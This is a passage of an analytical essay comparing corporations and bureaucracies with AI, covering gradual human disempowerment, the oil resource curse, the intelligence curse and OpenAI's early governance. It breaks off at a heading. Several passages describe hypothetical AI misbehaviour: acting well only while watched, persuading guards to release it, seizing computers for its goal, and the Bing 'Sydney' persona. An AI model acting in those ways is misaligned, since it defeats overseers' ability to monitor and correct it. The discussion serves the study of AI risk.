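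The best-known version of the analogy comes from the novelist Charles Stross, who called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in a speech to a hackers' congress (Stross 2017). He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. Companies make many different things, but each has to bring in revenue or fail. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Marx had described a similar pressure on owners to keep enlarging their capital.

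Stross did not think the car industry alone was a pure maximiser, but together with oil companies, road builders and insurers, it had reshaped towns and laws around the car. Road accidents killed about 1.25 million people a year. He credited regulation with making cars much safer and cleaner, but thought it often failed because agencies hire from the industries they oversee and rules arrive late. The European Union's rule on website cookies, for example, appeared in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. He expected laws to work even less well against software that changes faster than courts and parliaments can act.

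In the same month, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison to argue against fears of AI. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology executives found this plausible because they ran their own companies the same way, growing as fast as possible and ignoring the damage. The imagined AI lacks what he called insight, the ability to ask whether its course of action is a good idea. He granted that the people who run corporations have this ability, but argued that capitalism does not reward them for using it. He worried much more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on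 Ezra Klein Show*, he later told an interviewer that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it.

### Systems that work from summaries

Danzig (2022) developed the analogy more carefully in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*. He argued that markets, bureaucracies and AI look for patterns in the few figures they take in, without understanding what causes those patterns. A falling barometer similarly predicts rain without causing it. This description fits the AI of 2022 better than the models of late 2026, which can plan and carry out long research projects.

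Danzig also thought that people complain about not understanding a bureaucracy when they mind much more that it does not understand them. A widow whose circumstances match none of the boxes on a pension form wants someone to see that her case is different, rather than an explanation of how the office works.

His main practical suggestion was to supervise AI the way organisations supervise junior officials. Engineers usually test a machine before they accept it and then trust it to go on working, whereas a new official goes through probation and regular audits, and her managers widen her duties or remove her depending on the results. This is sensible advice for systems that keep meeting new situations, but it brings in the principal-agent problem. An official who wants a promotion may behave well only while her managers are watching, and an AI system might do the same.

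Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe large AI models as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies are other examples. A language model connects its user to the huge number of people who wrote the text it learned from, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. They consider it a category error to see such a model as a future agent. In their view, the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

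They use this idea to question whether AI would let rulers run a state exactly as they wish. In the 1930s, the US agency that created public jobs had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. As with economic planning by computer, someone has to decide how much each aim matters. AI would not necessarily end the struggle between rulers and their officials either. Chinese provincial officials already manipulate the growth figures by which Beijing judges them. If Beijing used a language model to summarise their reports, the officials could write them to get a favourable summary.

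Farrell and Shalizi are convincing about bureaucracy, but their claim about agents does not settle much about risk. They hold that markets have no intentions, yet they write that markets have destroyed older and more intimate ways of life. A system can therefore override what people want without having intentions. Developers now give AI models a goal and a set of tools and leave them to work for hours. If such a system emptied someone's bank account, the harm would be much the same whether or not it had real intentions.

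### What a corporation cannot do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, a collective one combines many lesser minds, and a quality one thinks better than any person can. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserved that term for groups far more capable than any that exist.

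Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of danger from superintelligent AI, set out how corporations differ from it in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any single engineer could, because many people can work on different parts. Strategy is harder to divide, so a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have picked its best player but would probably still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet.

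Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has used a simple model to show why large groups gain so little on such tasks. In a version of this model, each person's idea for solving a problem has a quality score. The scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. A company asks some of its staff for ideas and uses the best one. The last column shows the results if colleagues tend to think alike, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores.

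| People asked | Average score of the best idea, if people think independently | Average score of the best idea, if they think alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |

The first nine extra people add 31 points to the best independent idea, while the last 900 add only 15. These figures are optimistic, because they hold only if managers always recognise the best idea. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator at first took for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, but a committee of good human players would probably have rejected it.

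Corporations are also slow. Suppose a project requires 90 decisions, each of which depends on the one before and takes a person a day. Hiring more people won't speed it up. Software that made each decision in five minutes would finish in seven and a half hours. But if the project also needs ten laboratory tests of nine days each, run one after another, the company would take 180 days and the software about 90. Faster thinking therefore matters most in work such as trading or hacking, where little has to happen in the physical world. Miles thinks governments can control corporations in large part because corporations are slow.

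Yudkowsky adds that the people inside a corporation have lives and consciences of their own. An executive who has a rival murdered may go to prison, while the shareholders get most of the profit. Tobacco companies have behaved appallingly, but he thinks even their staff would balk at turning everyone into paperclips. A corporation also has to deal with governments and other companies whose people are just as clever and think just as fast, and it cannot copy its best people. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google with a million AI equivalents of its best engineers and copies of whole successful teams working on a thousand projects at once.

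Employees' consciences are a weaker safeguard than this suggests, since each employee may see only a harmless part of a harmful plan. Yudkowsky also compares real corporations with an imagined machine that has a single goal, improves its own thinking and outpaces all its rivals. An AI system might have only some of these dangerous traits, and would then differ from a corporation less than he suggests.

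### How AI teams have become more like companies

To keep his comparison simple, Miles ignored the possibility that corporations use AI. As of late 2026, corporations use it widely, and developers run AI models in large teams that divide up work much as a company's staff do. The table compares these teams with a large corporation and with the machine that Yudkowsky fears.

| | Large corporation | Teams of AI agents in late 2026 | Yudkowsky's imagined machine |
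|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Decides over days or months | Work very fast on computers, but wait for experiments and for people's approval | Acts before people can react |
| **Parts** | People, who can object, resign or talk to the police | Copies of one or a few models, which developers train to refuse some tasks | Copies that cooperate perfectly |
| **Goals** | Profit, mixed with what managers and staff want | Assigned tasks, mixed with tendencies from training that nobody fully understands | One goal, without limit |
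| **Copying** | Has to hire and train people | Operators can start many copies if they have enough chips | Copies itself wherever it finds computers |
| **Means of stopping it** | Laws, rivals, strikes, lost customers | Operators can switch them off | Perhaps none |

The gap between companies and AI has narrowed most in the ability to divide a large project among specialists, which AI used to lack. Companies have meanwhile become faster, at least in tasks such as programming that they can hand over to AI agents.

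AI teams also have some of the weaknesses of companies. The copies of Claude in Shen and colleagues' experiment often ignored one another's emails, although Yudkowsky had expected copies of an AI to coordinate perfectly. Copies are also likely to have similar ideas. If the correlation between scores in the model above were 0.9, the best of 1,000 ideas would average only about 120. Developers can make the ideas more varied by giving the copies different instructions or by mixing several models. They can also replace all the copies at once with a better model, which no company can do with its staff.

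The other differences between corporations and AI are still large. A company needs months to train a new engineer, while an operator with spare chips can start another agent in minutes. An agent also has no family or pension to lose and cannot go to prison. Its training may make it refuse a harmful order, but every copy shares any flaw in that training.

In one respect, current AI is easier to stop than a corporation. The owner of the computers that an AI agent runs on can turn them off, whereas a government that wants to close a large company may face years of litigation. This advantage depends on the owner noticing the problem in time and being willing to act.

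### What follows from the comparison

Some people conclude that AI risk is nothing new. Societies have lived with powerful artificial agents for centuries and become much richer, they argue, so they can probably live with AI too. Danzig gives this view some support when he observes that people once found markets and bureaucracies unnatural and later got used to them. But people can also get used to harmful things, and Danzig warns that societies took centuries to develop controls on these systems and will have much less time with AI.

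Yudkowsky calls this argument the "precedented therefore harmless" fallacy. It would work only if whatever restrained corporations also restrained AI. Several of those restraints worked because corporations consist of people who fear prison, or because corporations move slowly enough for parliaments to regulate them. The history of corporations isn't very reassuring either. The English East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858.

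Others conclude that AI risk must be real, because people already fail to control corporations. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* notes that companies already struggle to stick to their stated aims and rely on employees and middle managers who only partly share those aims. An article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, discussed in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, responds to people who think that anyone could simply unplug a dangerous AI. An AI powerful enough to be dangerous would probably be extremely valuable, so unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

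The stock exchange is a good example of why an off switch is of little use if everyone depends on the machine. But people do control corporations some of the time. Parliament shortened the working day in British mills, and chemical companies stopped making CFCs. AI developers can also put the same model through thousands of invented situations, compare its behaviour and retrain it, which no employer can do with an employee. The record of corporations is therefore a good reason to distrust safety plans that rely on a company's good intentions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular way of training AI will work.

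Chiang concluded that people should worry about capitalism instead. Scott Alexander replied the next month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and superintelligent AI would both pursue narrow goals at the expense of other human values, but argued that this resemblance cannot show that superintelligent AI will never exist. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he wrote, and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. He also pointed out that Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley took it up, so the personalities of technology executives cannot explain the fear.

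Some of Alexander's readers thought he had misread an essay that was mainly about capitalism, but he was entitled to answer Chiang's claim that the sincerity of these fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He didn't answer Chiang's point that a superintelligence could just as well be a harmless mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. The usual answer is Stross's point about revenue. The mathematician could prove more theorems with more computers, so it would have a reason to take other people's computers. A harmless goal could become dangerous in this way, but it might not, since developers might build a mathematician that stops after each proof.

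There is also little need to choose between worrying about corporations and worrying about AI. Large companies build the most powerful AI, and competition between them may make them careless. A law that forced these companies to test their models before release would restrain both the companies and the AI. Danzig expects the most immediate problems to come from how markets and bureaucracies use machines, which is close to what Chiang fears.

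### The people who steer AI

Federico Cugurullo (2024), who studies AI and cities, argues that talk of uncontrollable AI hides the people who control it. He mainly criticises a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which described an out-of-control race to build AI and asked laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months. He compares the belief that AI has a will of its own to how people talked about factory engines in the nineteenth century and home computers in the 1980s. He thinks people find it easier to imagine that a machine is alive than to learn how it works.

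Cugurullo draws on Marx, who saw an owner behind every factory machine, and on Winner, who insisted that somebody always chooses which technologies to develop. He sees governments with national strategies and companies in search of profit behind AI. He also cites Neom, a group of highly automated cities that Saudi Arabia's crown prince planned in the desert. The low-paid workers who label data for AI have no say in this, and neither do the people whose personal data the companies use. He therefore thinks the problem is political and that better algorithms and ethical codes cannot solve it. He wants citizens to take part in decisions about AI, including decisions to reject it. For example, public protest in 2022 stopped a plan to let San Francisco police use armed robots.

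Cugurullo is right to ask whose wishes AI serves, but people can control whether to build a machine without controlling what it does. A mill owner, for example, can choose to install a boiler but cannot guarantee that it will never burst. Winner himself described how people become unable to give up technologies they once chose, a point to which Cugurullo gives much less weight.

Some of his examples also count against him. He reports that Chinese technology companies have to keep innovating to survive in a ruthless market. So each company can choose its products but cannot slow the race alone, which is what Marx meant by the coercive laws of competition. The Saudi crown prince has about as much authority over Neom as anyone could have, yet Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres of its planned 170-kilometre city by 2030. The open letter asked governments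 to impose a pause if the laboratories refused one, so it did not treat AI as unstoppable either.

### The anarchist case against control

The anarchist writer William Gillis thinks it is a mistake to try to gain total control over new minds. In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), he challenges the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He argues that a mind that is good at science must sometimes replace its whole picture of the world and then work out what its old goals mean in the new one. Someone who lived to please the gods and then stops believing in them faces this problem. Gillis thinks only minds with fairly flexible values can cope with it, so a superintelligence would probably not keep pursuing a goal like making paperclips for ever.

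He also fears what controlling AI would do to people. A very clever AI might persuade its guards to release it, so anyone determined to contain it would want guards who could never change their minds, and would look for ways to produce them. Governments could use the same methods on everyone else, along with the surveillance needed to find secret AI projects. People who set out to control AI would then be building the instruments of a tyranny, which is the anarchists' old argument about means and ends.

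Gillis compares AI to children, who may outgrow their parents without becoming their enemies. He would rather make society hard to conquer than make AI obedient. People would share discoveries openly and punish anyone who sought power in secret, and there would be no governments for an ambitious AI to take over. He thinks this could work because even a superintelligence couldn't predict billions of people well enough to rule them, much as Hayek thought no planner could know enough to run an economy.

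Flexible values can change for better or worse. A person who stops believing in the gods may turn to charity or to making money. Human children usually come to care about other people partly because they inherit human feelings and depend on their families for years, and an AI might do neither. Gillis accepts that nobody knows which values much cleverer minds would adopt, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to release one that people could not correct afterwards. A conqueror also does not have to predict what everyone will do, as Franco's army showed when it took Spain.

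His alternative would also need some of the control he rejects, because someone has to discover secret projects and be strong enough to stop them. Discovering them would be harder than it was for the fishers of Alanya to see one another's nets, because nobody can tell from the outside what a data centre is doing.

Many alignment researchers want to be able to stop or correct an AI system while they are still unsure what it will do, much as a parent holds a toddler's hand near a busy road. This is a more modest aim than total control. Gillis's warning applies better to what happens once they are no longer unsure. Parents normally let go as the child grows up, but a company or government that can control powerful minds may have strong reasons never to do the same.

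## What happens when institutions no longer need people

A company or government that controls powerful AI could manage with far fewer people than past institutions needed. Mill owners needed spinners, the Soviet state needed peasants to grow its grain, and even a secret police force needs informers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions stay aligned with people largely because they need them. If AI removes that need, people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system ever rebels.

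### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's economies and states serve people fairly well, though imperfectly and not automatically. One reason is that people steer them explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions cannot run without people. A café serves coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone needs their work. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

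The next premise is that AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, including the work in any new jobs. A firm that insisted on human staff would then face pressure from competitors that used AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would give employers another reason to use it.

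The explicit controls would then also weaken. A strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and a boycott matters less when the boycotters have little to spend. It is less clear why voting would weaken, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues argue that politicians would rely on AI to propose, draft and interpret laws, until neither politicians nor voters could follow what the state was doing. Automated surveillance and policing could also stop protests before they grew, so rulers would risk less by cutting back citizens' rights.

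The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it so easily.

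Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses reinforce one another. A company that saves money by replacing staff can spend some of it on lobbying against limits on AI, and then replace more staff. Using one institution to make up for losses in another can also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, everyone could afford food, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

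### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people control a shrinking share of the economy, even if they grow richer. Disempowerment is absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households buy 70 of them, roughly the American share. Firms and agencies run largely by AI buy the other 30. Household spending grows by 2% a year and theirs by 15%.

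| Year | Household spending | Other spending | Households' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 10 | 85 | 121 | 41% |
| 20 | 104 | 491 | 17% |
| 30 | 127 | 1,986 | 6% |

After 30 years, households' wishes guide only 6% of what the economy makes. Most households might not notice anything wrong, because they can spend about 80% more than at the start.

Relative disempowerment can become absolute when people and machines compete for something that nobody can make more of, such as land. If buyers as a whole keep spending the same share of their money on land, its price rises in line with total spending, which has grown about 21-fold. Household budgets have grown only 1.8-fold, so households can afford

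1.8 / 21 ≈ 0.09

of the land they could afford before. This assumes that automated firms want land as much as people do. A data centre takes up little room, but the solar farms to power it take up much more.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of restoring their influence. Citizens who control 6% of the economy but can still pass and enforce a law to change that would not be permanently disempowered.

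### Did rulers serve people because they needed them?

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, work and military service. The same kind of reasoning led Block to expect governments to please investors.

History only partly supports the idea that being needed protects people, because it protects them only if they are also able to refuse. The fourteenth-century plague killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people and made labour scarce. English landowners tried to hold wages down by law in 1351, but wages rose over the following century and serfdom faded. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later dealt with scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. Slave plantations also depended on their workers but gave them no rights.

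Cases in which the powerful stopped needing people are rarer. In the Scottish Highlands, chiefs had once valued their tenants for both rent and military service. By the early nineteenth century they no longer fought private wars, and sheep paid better than small farms. Marx reports in *Capital* that the Countess of Sutherland's agents drove out about 15,000 people between 1814 and 1820, and that 131,000 sheep had replaced them by 1825. The tenants had no vote, and soldiers enforced the evictions. The evictions are close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, except that the rest of Britain and its colonies still needed workers, so many of the evicted could start again elsewhere.

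People have also won concessions by posing a threat to elites. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a formal model of why capitalism survives, assumes that elites concede just enough to prevent a revolt. It cites Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was high. In the 1880s, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck gave workers social insurance while banning socialist organisations. Unemployed people can still riot, so this source of influence could outlast the need for labour, unless AI makes the police much stronger. In the model, rulers also have to build their promises into institutions such as the franchise, because nobody would believe a promise that lasted only as long as the threat. Those institutions might give people some protection after the threat had gone.

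### What oil money does to governments

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a more systematic test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. He tested three explanations and found at least tentative support for each. Oil money may let rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pay for larger security forces, or grow the economy without the social changes that usually lead people to demand democracy.

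In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that something else, such as a country's earlier history, might explain both its dictatorship and its reliance on oil. They therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, they found signs of a curse in only 8. In 19, democracy rose with resource income, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no curse when they used a statistical model of 163 countries.

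*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, and foreign companies took much of the profit. Governments then seized the oil industry or renegotiated its terms, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil did so more than twice as often as those producing $100 per person, and five times as often as those producing $500.

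They also criticised the count of 53 countries because it lacked a comparison group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other states changed much more, so the oil states' gains do not show that oil was harmless to democracy.

The estimated effect is modest and depends on when it is assumed to begin. On a democracy scale from 0 to 100, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by 1 point if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Researchers have also continued to disagree about the evidence. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and concluded that there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think other researchers mistook particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern.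 They point out that oil helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

Andersen and Ross report in a footnote that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but on average has no effect on countries that are already democracies. Norway, for example, stayed democratic even though fuel exports made up more than 13% of its economy in 1995. This offers some reassurance to rich democracies that may soon live on income from AI. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in its army, and a government with sufficiently capable AI might not need people for those jobs.

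### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the comparison to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago wrote that AGI resembles coal or oil more than the plough or the computer. Ploughs and computers gave those in power a reason to train workers, because they made workers more productive. Drago and Laine expect that reason to disappear once companies and states earn their income from AI.

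Suppose a government collects 40% of national income in tax, and a training scheme costs £1 billion. If the scheme raises what workers produce by £4 billion, it brings in £1.6 billion in tax, so even a selfish government gains £0.6 billion. If AI already does most of the work the scheme trains people for, the scheme might raise output by only £1 billion, bringing in £0.4 billion and leaving the government £0.6 billion worse off. A government that cares about its citizens, or fears losing their votes, may pay for the scheme anyway. Replacing workers with AI can therefore remove a government's financial motive for treating people well, and the result depends on how strong its other motives are.

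*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the oil comparison to urge governments to start taxing AI use while they still have a reason to look after citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi and Omani citizens have free schools and hospitals but lack a say in government. Their rulers provide these services partly because they fear unrest. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on things like housing and jobs.

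AI may also be less profitable than oil. Oil from a good field sells for many times what it costs to pump, and whoever controls the field can keep others from pumping it. If many companies sold similar AI models, competition would push the price towards the cost of running them, and customers would get most of the benefit. The resource curse is therefore much more likely if a few companies or governments control the best models or the chips they run on.

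Drago and Laine want developers to spread AI tools that keep ordinary people economically useful, because they doubt that better institutions alone would be stable. They worry mainly about a few powerful people who no longer need everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think even those few could lose control, because AI systems would make more and more of their decisions too.

### Checking as the work that remains

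Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI could make the human work of checking its results more valuable. The cost of automating a task falls as computers improve, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. They expect a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check.

Imagine a law firm whose lawyers can check 500 contracts a week. If its AI agents draft 5,000, the lawyers can check only 10% of them. The rest look finished, but nobody knows which ones are wrong. The table gives Catalini and colleagues' names for each kind of work, with an invented example.

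| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: translating a menu | Runaway risk zone: running a pension fund for 30 years |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: fitting a suit | Pure tacit zone: bringing up a child |

If checking is scarce, the people who can do it keep some bargaining power, which counts against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Catalini and colleagues see several ways for people to lose it. Lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting simple ones, so a firm that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of experts. When experienced staff record what they know, they also teach AI to replace them. Firms may skip the checks because they keep the profit from fast work while others bear much of the risk. Using AI to check AI may not solve the problem, because two similar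 models may miss the same mistakes. The result could be what Catalini and colleagues call a hollow economy, in which measured output soars while people get less of what they wanted.

The assumption that checking needs people is too strong for some kinds of work. A computer can verify a formal proof or run tests on a program far faster than any person. The assumption is more convincing when checking means deciding whether a result is what somebody wanted, since only that person can settle that.

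### Where the figures stand in late 2026

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, among other measures, and write that it has stayed near 60% of American output for over a century. The Penn World Table, one of the sources they cite, starts in 1950, so it cannot support the claim for earlier years.

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total of all income from production. This puts 2026 on track to be the first year that share is below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026).

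The new figure covers only employees, whereas the Penn World Table also counts work by the self-employed, so the gap between them does not show that workers have lost ten percentage points since 2025. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which employees earn 50, the self-employed earn 10, and the rest is mostly profit and rent. The employees' share is 50%. Labour's share is 60% if all self-employed income counts as pay for work, or about 56% (50/90) if statisticians divide that income between work and capital in the same proportion as everyone else's.

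On the narrower measure, the American share fell from about 58% in 1970 to about 52% in 2022, before most companies used generative AI. AI therefore cannot explain most of the decline, although it may be adding to it.

Studies differ on whether AI has reduced employment among young workers, whom it might be expected to affect first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth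 hiring decline* (2026) notes that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure.

The French and American results fit the worry that firms will stop training beginners, while the Canadian one suggests a weak job market may be part of the cause. None of these figures measures influence directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Kulveit and colleagues list its tipping points among the questions for future research.

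### Conflict and backlash

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that speeds up people's loss of influence but none that slows it. People in the scenario barely resist their own decline. He thinks this is unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers whose union demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

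Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI, and the United States mostly relies on voluntary rules. He uses "social singularity" to mean a point when people react so strongly to the expected arrival of superhuman AI that they change its course. A forecast of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it.

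He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a revolt broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power. He also gives no estimate of how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure to adopt AI.

English history supports both sides. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made breaking certain machines punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 also lost, but even a defeated revolt can frighten people into sharing power. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, which helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832.

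Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt but thought a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down. If so, backlash is most likely to succeed early, while governments still rely on human police and taxpayers. They also warn that countries which limit AI could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the places where people have the least say. Jedlička's point about divergence does not remove this danger, because if countries choose different paths and compete, selection can act on the differences between them, as it did with careful and careless firms.

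### Votes and shares without work

People can keep their influence after they stop working. Retired people vote in large numbers, and few politicians in rich democracies dare to cut their pensions. This counts against the claim that explicit controls fail once people stop being useful. The evidence is imperfect, though, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the state still depends on those workers.

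People could also live on a share of the profits from AI. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut, but Alaskans still receive a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares proposals for sharing income at three stages: when AI is only a tool, when it fully automates some essential tasks, and when it automates them all. These comparisons help a government choose a policy, but they do not explain why a government that no longer needed its citizens would keep paying them.

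Owning shares may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists during the Industrial Revolution despite its great wealth. Households that live on their dividends will fall behind owners who reinvest everything. A household might not mind owning a smaller share of a much richer world, unless the other owners could outbid it for land or buy the laws they wanted.

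In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) look for a way to give people the kind of leverage workers get from being able to strike. For example, if every citizen held a key to a small share of the country's AI chips, enough people acting together could still shut down part of the economy. The keys would have to be very hard to confiscate, since a government facing such a strike would want to do so.

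### Advisers and delegates

AI might also help people defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with automated companies and agencies. A tenant with such a delegate could challenge a 400-page contract that no human lawyer would have time to read for her. But Kulveit and colleagues do not think that aligning each AI system with its user is sufficient. Rents could keep rising because data centres can pay more for the land, even if the tenant's delegate and the landlord's both serve their clients perfectly.

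*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models what can happen to one person who relies on an AI adviser. It measures disempowerment as

what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what they can now expect to achieve,

with both amounts judged by the goals they had at the start. Suppose an investor could have earned £100 without advice. If she ends up with £80, she has lost £20. If a good adviser brings her £130, the measure is −£30, and she is better off. Under the model's assumptions, though, what she could secure while ignoring the adviser falls as its influence over her grows. She might now earn only £60 alone, and would be badly exposed if the adviser's owner changed its instructions. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what she wants.

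*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of disempowerment, such as a chatbot reinforcing someone's false beliefs or making value judgements for them. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though these were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. The paper predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If teams that let the AI make the judgements work faster, they may win even when their human members would have chosen differently. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a company that trains its models to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse.

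## Whether AI companies can follow their own stated intentions

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most advanced AI, began with promises about how they would use it. Their founders expected commercial pressure to make those promises hard to keep, so they gave people who had no share in the profits some power over people who did. Both companies have since changed important parts of these arrangements, which makes them useful cases for judging how far founders can bind an institution to their intentions.

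### OpenAI turns to investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), its founders promised to develop AI that would benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A board controlled the charity and had no shareholders to satisfy. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any other careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead.

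Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI but gave less than $140 million. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need billions for computers and staff, and set up a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any returns above that would go to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, as Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. The charity's board kept formal control, but the charity's work now depended on investors' money.

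### The dismissal that lasted five days

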